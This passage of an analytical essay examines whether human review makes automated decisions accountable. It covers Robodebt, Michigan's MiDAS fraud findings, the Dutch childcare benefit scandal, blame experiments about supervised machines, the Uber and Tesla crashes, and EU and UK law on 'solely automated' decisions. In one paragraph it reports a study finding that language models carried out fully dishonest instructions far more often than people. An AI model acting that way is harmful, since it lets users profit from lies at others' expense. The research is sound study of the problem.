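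By 3 March the warning had disappeared. The draft proposal for cabinet stated that no legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the legal problem had gone away in those few weeks.

Newspapers began reporting wrong debts in December 2016, along with the suicide of a young man. DSS then obtained an opinion in which one of its own lawyers, without citing any statute or case, called averaging acceptable "as a last resort". DSS gave the opinion to the Ombudsman, who was investigating. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials also gave him the 2014 warning, with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then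 quoted his report against all critics, much as the agencies in Green's examples pointed to their reviewers.

Members of an appeals tribunal identified the mistake and set aside debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. DHS corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in draft that the practice was not permissible, but nobody at DSS had the draft finalised or acted on it.

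The scheme ended only after two people took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped relying on them alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* discusses automation bias as one reason so many people recognised the flaws but did not challenge the output. That explanation may fit some staff who handled individual debts, but it does not fit officials who had the legal advice and kept it from cabinet, because they were not deferring to a computer.

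### What happened to the officials

A taskforce of the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, who had headed DHS, committed 12 of the breaches. She failed to ensure that anyone sought legal advice and created a culture that kept staff from raising problems.

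The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. NACC did not start investigating until April 2025. In March 2026 it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Mark Withnell intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both had retired by the time the report appeared. The report concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to establish criminal offences, as quoted in The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

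Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* lists Morrison and Campbell among the four people NACC cleared. This does not contradict the taskforce, because NACC had to apply a legal definition of corruption, and an official can fail badly at her job without meeting it. But it means the two gravest findings concern lies told to other officials about the scheme, not anyone's choice to treat an average as proof of a debt.

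The Robodebt Royal Commission noticed that officials could escape discipline by leaving. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended letting the Public Service Commissioner investigate former agency heads. Staff who help such inquiries may also be mistreated for it. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports an employee's allegation that Services Australia mistreated her because she took part in the Royal Commission.

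### MiDAS and the inference of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency averaged wages too, and went further by treating the resulting discrepancies as possible fraud. Its software, MiDAS, which went live in October 2013, spread the wages employers reported for each quarter evenly over 13 weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder gives an example in her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals decision from the Sixth Circuit. A woman draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS credits her with $100 in every week of the quarter, so her January benefits look improper.

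The software then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". The first question was whether she had intentionally given false information, and the second was why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. Answering "no" to the first made no difference. The second had eight possible answers, none of which was that she had met the conditions. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified her claim, MiDAS determined that she had committed fraud. Four other answers counted as honest mistakes, and only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

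The software also found fraud if a claimant did not answer within ten days, or 14 for some people who received letters by post. Federal investigators later concluded that most of the fraud findings were based on a failure to respond. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) notes that the software had no way to determine anyone's intentions.

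People often did not respond because MiDAS searched back six years and sent letters to whatever address the agency had on file. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in that case, did not see the questionnaire in her online account. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. She discovered the full amount on her credit report as she prepared to file for bankruptcy. State auditors found that over 90% of calls to the phone number on the letters went unanswered.

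### What Michigan's staff changed

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. According to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The 93% figure that Crootof and colleagues cite comes from an earlier, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Batchelder notes that this figure has since been questioned.

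A reversal did not always mean the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of these cases it had overpaid the claimant, but the claimant had not intended fraud.

The investigators may have prevented some wrong accusations, but they let many others through because they followed the same "logic trees" as the software, the agency's if-then rules for finding fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 staff-handled findings covered by an interim review. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter.

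A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS only recommend decisions and let an examiner make them. The agency did not take this advice, but following it might not have helped much, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it. CSG also recommended spreading earnings over time when better information was missing, and changing a culture in which staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud, though those staff were probably the claimants' best protection.

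### Who paid in Michigan

Everyone connected with MiDAS could say that someone else was responsible. FAST, the software company, had written the code, but agency witnesses testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. CSG's chief executive said that his firm had no power to set policy. The manager in charge of collecting the debts had no power to stop collection. The forms carried Sharon Moffett-Massey's name under the words "authorized by", but the system was largely in place when she became director in April 2014.

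In a 2021 ruling, also called *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the court dismissed the claims against three managers who had not shaped the forms or policies. It held that a jury should decide the claims against Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit. Geskey testified that he had recommended against the logic trees, but it was unclear whether he had told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. In September 2015 a federal official told Moffett-Massey in writing that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

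No jury heard the case against them, because the Sixth Circuit ruled two to one in 2023 that both had qualified immunity. This protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke already clearly established law. The four remaining plaintiffs had all stopped receiving benefits before the accusations, and they had 30 days and several levels of appeal before the state took any money. The majority knew of no earlier case that made such a procedure unlawful. It agreed that MiDAS was hard to defend as policy, but said it would have ruled the same way if staff had carried out every step.

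Batchelder would have let a jury hear the evidence. She thought the harm occurred when the agency declared people guilty, and that a right to appeal was of little use to people who did not know they had been accused.

The state itself settled an earlier lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection and review the automated findings. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can generally sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the vote was four to three. Michigan settled that case for $20 million, on top of more than $20.8 million it had already set out to refund. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, and the two officials whose roles the court had examined most closely paid no damages.

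### The Dutch families who could not prove every payment

In the Netherlands, software mostly chose whom to investigate, and people did the rest. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had qualified. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. The applications with the highest scores went to caseworkers.

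The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and that this was discriminatory. Low income could also raise a family's score. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the caseworker received no explanation of a high score. She had a reason to suspect the family but no information she could use to check that suspicion.

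Managers also put families under suspicion without using the model. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used an Eindhoven childminding agency that it suspected of fraud. A government advisory committee later described the authority's approach to such groups as institutional bias.

The families suffered most from what followed a check. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 in a year. The state paid €10,000 and she had to pay the other €2,000, but she could prove only €1,500 of it. She had evidence for €11,500 of the €12,000, so under a proportionate rule she would keep about €9,583 and repay €417. The tax authority demanded the whole €10,000 back. If it also attributed her debt to intent or gross negligence, she could not get a standard payment plan.

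The authority said the law required this, and for years the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could consider what parents had paid. Parliament had not amended the law in the meantime, so the authority and the court had chosen the harsh reading when the law allowed another.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had written in March 2017 that the authority had treated the Eindhoven families reprehensibly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. That December a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had done the parents an unprecedented injustice. It blamed ministers, civil servants, the administrative courts and parliament itself.

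The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election in March and formed a new government a year after resigning. Public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority, itself part of the state, fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each.

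### Harm from the software and harm from the rules

The three cases look alike from the outside, but the software had a different job in each.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Averaged income and raised debts | Averaged wages, found fraud and began collection | Chose which families to check |
| Most harmful rule | An average proves a debt | Silence proves fraud | One unproven payment can cancel a year's benefit |
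| Who could have changed the rule | Senior officials and ministers | The agency's director | The tax authority, the courts or parliament |
| Staff in individual cases | As few as possible | None in most of the findings reviewed | A caseworker for each flagged application |
| Main consequences | Refunds, breaches of the code of conduct, two corruption findings | Refunds, settlements, immunity for two officials | Compensation, a fine, the government's resignation |

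If DHS had averaged incomes by hand, it would have raised the same kind of false debts but sent far fewer than 20,000 letters a week. Using the software without averaging would have produced a long list of mismatches for officers to investigate. Most of the harm therefore came from the averaging policy, and automation made it practical to apply that policy to hundreds of thousands of people, much as PXDX made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims.

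Robodebt's software also had faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Testing can find faults like these, but DHS launched the system before it had properly evaluated the pilots or tested the screens on users.

In the Dutch case, removing the model would have changed which families were subject to the repayment rule, and perhaps how many. Without the rule, flagged families would still have faced an intrusive check, but usually only a modest bill. The discrimination was a separate harm attributable to the model and the people who let it use nationality, even when a family owed nothing.

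### Whether a reviewer would have helped

In 2015 DHS ran a manual version of Robodebt, which serves as something close to an experiment. Staff handled the cases instead of software, but they were still instructed to raise a debt from the employer's figure when someone did not reply. An official who approved the shop assistant's debt under that instruction would have been giving it only nominal review, however carefully she checked the division. Under the old procedure, an officer would have obtained the pay records and seen that the wages stopped in December.

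Michigan's investigators were in between. They could bring in new facts in some cases, but they had to follow logic trees when deciding what to conclude from an unanswered questionnaire. The Dutch caseworkers examined individual files and could request documents, but the repayment rule made every gap in those documents so expensive that a more thorough caseworker could do a family more harm.

A reviewer would have helped in Australia and Michigan if she had been able to get better evidence and free to act on it. In the Netherlands, she would also have needed a different rule. The Australian tribunal members had the evidence and the authority to reject averaging, but they protected only the people who appealed, because DHS refused to apply their reasoning to other cases.

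Both governments have since required more human involvement, with mixed results. Michigan law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. But Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) quotes a lawyer who was still getting daily calls about similar problems. Australia changed its law in 2022 so that a person would consider a jobseeker's circumstances before the government cancelled their payments. According to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’*, the Ombudsman found that a computer error still led to 964 automatic cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024.

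Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. The order of events supports him, because Robodebt began with a savings target that officials could not meet under existing law. A reviewer at the end of the process would have threatened that target as much as the old compliance officers did.

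### Whether anyone was responsible

Robodebt and MiDAS both applied fixed rules that officials had approved and could read, so neither left the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. In Australia, the evidence that officials knew of the legal problem is strong, since the people who prepared the cabinet proposal had seen the legal warning weeks earlier. But the consequences did not match the decision. It took more than ten years from that proposal for an official body to name two people as corrupt, and by then both had left their jobs and could not be dismissed.

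The evidence against Michigan's leaders is weaker. The clearest federal warning came after they had switched off the automatic findings, and nobody has established that Geskey's advice reached the director who could have acted on it. But not having been told is a poor defence for someone whose job was to approve a form that accused people of fraud. She could have read the questionnaire and asked what would happen to someone who never received it. Qualified immunity left her responsibility undecided, because no earlier court had condemned a procedure quite like this one. The same problem will recur whenever an agency is the first to automate something.

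The Dutch scandal comes closer to the problem of many hands. Parliament passed a strict law, officials read it even more strictly, judges confirmed their reading, and ministers wanted results against fraud. Each could cite the others, but each could also have stopped, and Palmen's memo shows that someone inside the system could see what was wrong. The strongest case for a true gap in responsibility is narrower and concerns the risk model. Officials are responsible for building it and for including nationality, but no one may ever have known why it picked one mother and not a neighbour with the same income and passport.

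## Who is blamed when a supervised machine fails

Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps expect some machine failures to leave nobody to blame. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests instead that people will blame the nearest person, even if she had very little control. Psychologists have tested whom people blame, mostly by asking them about invented car crashes. Their experiments give some idea of how people will assign blame, but cannot settle whether it is deserved.

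### When the driver and the car both err

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked Americans about cars with two drivers, one that steers and one that monitors and can take over. Either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the monitor wrongly swerved into a pedestrian whom the first driver would have missed. Participants rated the monitor about 64 points more blameworthy than the other driver on a 100-point scale. Whether the monitor was human made no reliable difference.

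In other stories both drivers erred, because the one steering headed for the pedestrian and the one monitoring did nothing. Participants now blamed the machine less than the person, regardless of which was steering. A machine that steered scored 68 for blame when its monitor was another machine, but 57 when its monitor was a person, although it did the same thing in both cases.

The size of this discount varied a great deal.

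| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short crash descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short crash descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas in which someone would die either way | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The fifth study is the best guide to what the general public thinks, and a gap of 2.6 points is unlikely to settle many arguments about a crash. The study is still evidence against the idea that blame disappears. Participants rated each driver separately, so they could have given both low scores, but the person and the machine each averaged between 65 and 70.

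When a car hands over control suddenly, people may blame the driver more than these numbers suggest. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people read about a car that met a situation it could not handle and told the driver to take over at once. Some drivers had been paying attention, while others had been distracted for seconds or minutes. Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they rated her about 10 points more responsible than an attentive driver.

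That is reasonable if she chose to read the news, but participants judged drivers whose minds had wandered about as harshly. They also rated the car and its manufacturer more than 50 points below the driver, and this difference did not shrink as her ability to react fell. Philosophers treat control as a condition of responsibility, but these participants mostly ignored how much control the driver had, even though they noticed it.

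In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Joseph Avery also found that people mostly blamed the driver. He gave 30 people 16 reports of crashes that followed a handoff from car to driver. In some, the driver had hardly driven for weeks, or crashed moments after taking over. On a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), the average answer was 12.5. It rose only to about 15 when the scale named the company that created the AI instead of the AI itself. The sample was small, and with a single scale, people could blame one party more only by blaming the other less.

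### Judges and doctors who take a machine's advice

Avery then ran a study about bail with 130 new participants. In his story, an AI recommended bail of $40,000 for a young Black man when about $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge followed the recommendation, and the man stayed in jail until prosecutors dropped the charges. On a scale from 0 (the judge's fault) to 100 (the adviser's), participants' ratings averaged 38. They averaged 47 when a human expert had given the same advice. So participants gave the judge more of the blame for following a machine than for following a person.

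Avery also tested a remedy by telling some participants about research showing that people perform badly when a machine hands them a decision, and their average rose from 38 to 49. He suggests that judges could give jurors similar instructions. But the text he gave them stated that handoffs set people up for failure, which comes close to telling participants the answer. In a real trial, one side's expert would make that claim and the other side would dispute it.

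Mock jurors also judge doctors partly by what a machine advised. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had about 2,000 Americans judge a doctor whose patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard treatment, doctors were judged less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting it in favour of standard treatment gave doctors no similar protection.

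A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, shows the risk of disagreeing with a machine that turns out to be right. Participants read about a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. This rose to 73% when an AI had found the bleed. It was 50% when the AI had missed it too, but the difference from 56% could easily be chance.

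The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. A doctor who worries about lawsuits has a reason to accept the machine's findings, including its false alarms, even when she trusts her own reading more. Jurors can punish her for a bleed she dismissed, but an unnecessary follow-up scan seldom leads to a trial.

### Where the machine's share goes

Jurors cannot assign fault to software, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the blame people would otherwise give it. They showed 199 Americans invented cases, including one in which scammers cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. More than a third assigned some of it to the AI.

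The researchers then told participants that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the cases in which participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to show how common the shift is, but even the low figure matters to a victim who needs compensation.

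Suppose a victim lost $100,000, and jurors who would otherwise have found her faultless shift 10 percentage points of the fault from the AI to her. Her compensation falls by $10,000 in courts that reduce it in proportion to a victim's fault, and she gets nothing where any fault on her part bars a claim.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that any company or user who handles generative AI carelessly should be liable for all the compensation due. If jurors shifted blame to a user who has no money, the victim could then collect the whole sum from the company. She would still lose money if jurors shifted blame to her, because courts first reduce the compensation by her share of the blame.

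In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one partner asked the other to make money, and the other decided to do it by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on the partner who did the hacking, whether that was the human or the AI. If people judge benefit refusals in the same way, an agency that has an official click "approve" on the software's decision makes her look like the one who refused the claim, even if the software had already made the decision.

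### How responsible the overseer feels

The official may blame herself as well. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people on lending decisions that had gone wrong, for example because a bank's team had discriminated against applicants. Participants did not know which team member had caused the problem. They gave a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person.

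Participants held a person more responsible when that person's partner was an AI rather than another human, even when they imagined being that person. In one experiment, they rated their own responsibility at 56 with an AI partner and 45 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that AI has less autonomy, which led participants to infer that the person had the discretion. The teams were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by accepting blame.

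In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that ran into problems such as a broken camera or bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six to choose from and others with four, two or one. It never greyed out the correct action.

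People left with one action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also made the fastest and most accurate decisions. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt or how well they performed.

The design almost guaranteed the accuracy result, because the only action left was the right one. If the AI had sometimes removed the right action, the same design would have led participants to follow the AI's mistakes. Participants could always refuse to act, but they did so in only 44 of 2,800 decisions.

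In the experiment's last video, every action led to a crash. People who had a choice of actions still felt more responsible for the crash than people who had none, even though they couldn't have prevented it. An agency could presumably get the same effect by adding a "grant" button beside "refuse". The official would feel more responsible for the refusals, although she still had no payslips. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

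It is less clear whether people with only one action blamed the AI instead. Ratings of the developer did not change. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI either, but its results section reports a significant difference in them between people with one action and people with six.

People who give a machine instructions can also use it to distance themselves from wrongdoing. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine that reported for them. Honesty fell further when they chose the machine's training data. When they only had to set a goal between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

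Setting a goal let people profit from a lie without telling or ordering it. They may have felt less responsible, but the experiment measured their behaviour and could not prove the reason for it. Köbis and colleagues also gave instructions to both people and language models, and the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often. A manager who would never order an employee to refuse valid claims might still tell software to maximise savings, and the software would carry out the instruction.

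### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove, and relied on the operator instead. The car sounded an alert about a fifth of a second before it hit her.

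Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their growing complacency.

Awad and colleagues note that a county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the operator, for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years' probation. She was the only person convicted. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

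Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had a working brake and several seconds to use it, and she was not looking. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a road for hours while nothing happened. Bainbridge had written 35 years earlier that even a motivated person could not do this kind of task.

### The Tesla verdict

Thirteen months after the Tempe crash, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

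In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School Faculty Blog, 2025). Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The compensation is Tesla's third of roughly $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features. One would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, another would have used a camera to check that they were watching the road, and the third would have braked for obstacles outside the lane. The first two would have made the car less dependent on a driver who might stop paying attention.

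Tesla's supporters think the jury blamed the wrong party. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The Chamber also says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a car that brakes for objects beside the road may also brake for nothing and cause a collision behind it. This is a serious objection to the third feature. It does less to answer the complaint about the camera, since a camera is meant to catch a driver before he does something reckless.

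The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a share of fault does not measure how badly a company behaved, since a company could bear a third of the fault for a crash and still have knowingly ignored a danger. The appeals court will have to decide whether the evidence shows such conduct.

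The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The limit would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The verdict is unusual. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases had ended in dismissal or settlement before trial, and that Tesla turned down an offer to settle this one for $60 million. Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were the first victims in such a trial who had not been in the car. Tesla could blame McGee but not them, because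 they had never agreed to supervise the car.

### What brings blame to the company

In both crashes the operator was distracted by a phone, and the company had relied on a person to make up for what its system could not do. The operator was convicted in Arizona, while the company faced large damages in Florida. Much of the difference arose because the Arizona case was criminal and the Florida case was civil. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a crime, and a distracted driver is much easier to convict than a company whose failures are spread over many employees. A civil jury can hear evidence about design and divide fault by percentage. No civil jury did so for the Tempe crash, because Uber settled.

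Operators therefore face the most blame when they had an obvious last chance to act and were visibly doing something else. Blame shifts towards the company when the machine overrides a person who was right, as in the stories about swerving monitors. Beckers and colleagues cite studies in which blame also shifts towards the company when the car gives its occupant no way to take over. So a manufacturer that leaves in a steering wheel may protect itself from blame, even if nobody could use it in time.

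Public blame, felt responsibility and legal liability can differ for the same person. Someone whose screen offers only one action may feel that a crash was not her doing. The public may blame her anyway, since people blamed drivers only slightly less when the drivers were unable to react. A court could order her employer to pay. If an agency surveys its officials and finds that they feel responsible, that does not show whether they could have changed a decision.

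Participants in the car crash experiments still assigned blame, but they were told that something had gone wrong and given a list of who or what might be responsible. In a real crash, people can also see that something went wrong and who or what might be responsible. The claimant with the late wages has only a letter saying that she earned too much, and if she believes it, she has no reason to blame anyone.

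## Whether the law can tell real review from a signature

People may be able to challenge a decision about them just because software made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

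Rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions give companies a reason to add a person. An employee approves whatever the software produces, and the rules stop applying, although the decisions hardly change. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that the researcher Ben Wagner named this "quasi-automation" in 2019.

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job as an accounts clerk. Software from an outside supplier scores and ranks the applicants from their CVs. A recruiter takes four minutes to look at the names and scores and approve the top 20 for interview. The other 380 get a rejection email with the recruiter's name at the bottom. One of them, whose CV the recruiter never opened, came 212th because the software treated the two years she spent caring for her father as unemployment.

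If the software had sent those emails by itself, Article 22 would plainly apply. Because the recruiter spent four minutes on them, the company's lawyers can argue that the decisions were not solely automated. Reading every CV for five minutes would take more than 33 hours, so a signature gives them that argument in far less time. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how closely courts and regulators look at what she did.

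### What Uber could not show

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked quite closely at whether human review had been real. Drivers had brought three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises one of them, in which Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each driver's case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud, but nobody had heard the drivers' side.

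The court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's work was much more than symbolic. Uber could not give examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The finding overturned the lower court's decision on the point, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. The drivers could therefore rely on Article 22 and on a related right to an explanation. The court also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets entitled them to withhold how their fraud detection worked.

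Two courts considered Uber's claim of human review and reached opposite conclusions. The appeal court held the lack of evidence against Uber, which makes sense because a driver cannot find out what happened in an office in Kraków. But its finding concerns what Uber could prove. Some of the staff may have investigated carefully and left no record, and a company that reads the judgment might improve its records without changing its reviews.

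The company in the hiring example would do badly under the same approach. It could show that the recruiter opened the list and clicked "approve", but not that she had considered the applicant ranked 212th.

### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company ran the software and a person at another company used its output. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, supplied a score for how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

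The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

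*SCHUFA* makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer. If the company draws strongly on the supplier's ranking, the supplier may be making decisions about all 400 applicants, even though the recruiter gives approval afterwards. The supplier would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The judgment did not define "strongly" as a percentage, and a high rate of agreement with the score would not by itself show that a decision drew strongly on it. A recruiter who read every CV and chose the same 20 people before seeing the ranking would not have drawn on it.

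### A fine for having nobody there

In a simpler case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, the largest penalty so far. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French privacy regulator that worked on the case, Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers when it suspected fraud. It had also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

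The case began with a complaint from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The authority also faulted Uber for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000*. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

The fine and the 2023 judgment both involve Uber drivers who lost access to their accounts, but they addressed different questions. In 2023 the court had to decide whether the review that Uber described was more than a formality. In 2026 the authority found no review to assess, so its decision does not show how it would have treated an employee in Kraków who clicked "confirm" on every case. If the fine survives the appeal, companies will have a reason to involve a person. Some will introduce real review and others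 a cheaper imitation, depending on how likely they think it is that anyone will check.

### What the UK put in place of the ban

The UK has reduced the need to imitate human review. Since 5 February 2026 it has generally allowed solely automated decisions with significant effects, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and has a person intervene if they ask. Stricter limits still apply when the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health information.

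A decision is solely automated under the new law if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, explained this phrase in draft guidance in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome
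- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

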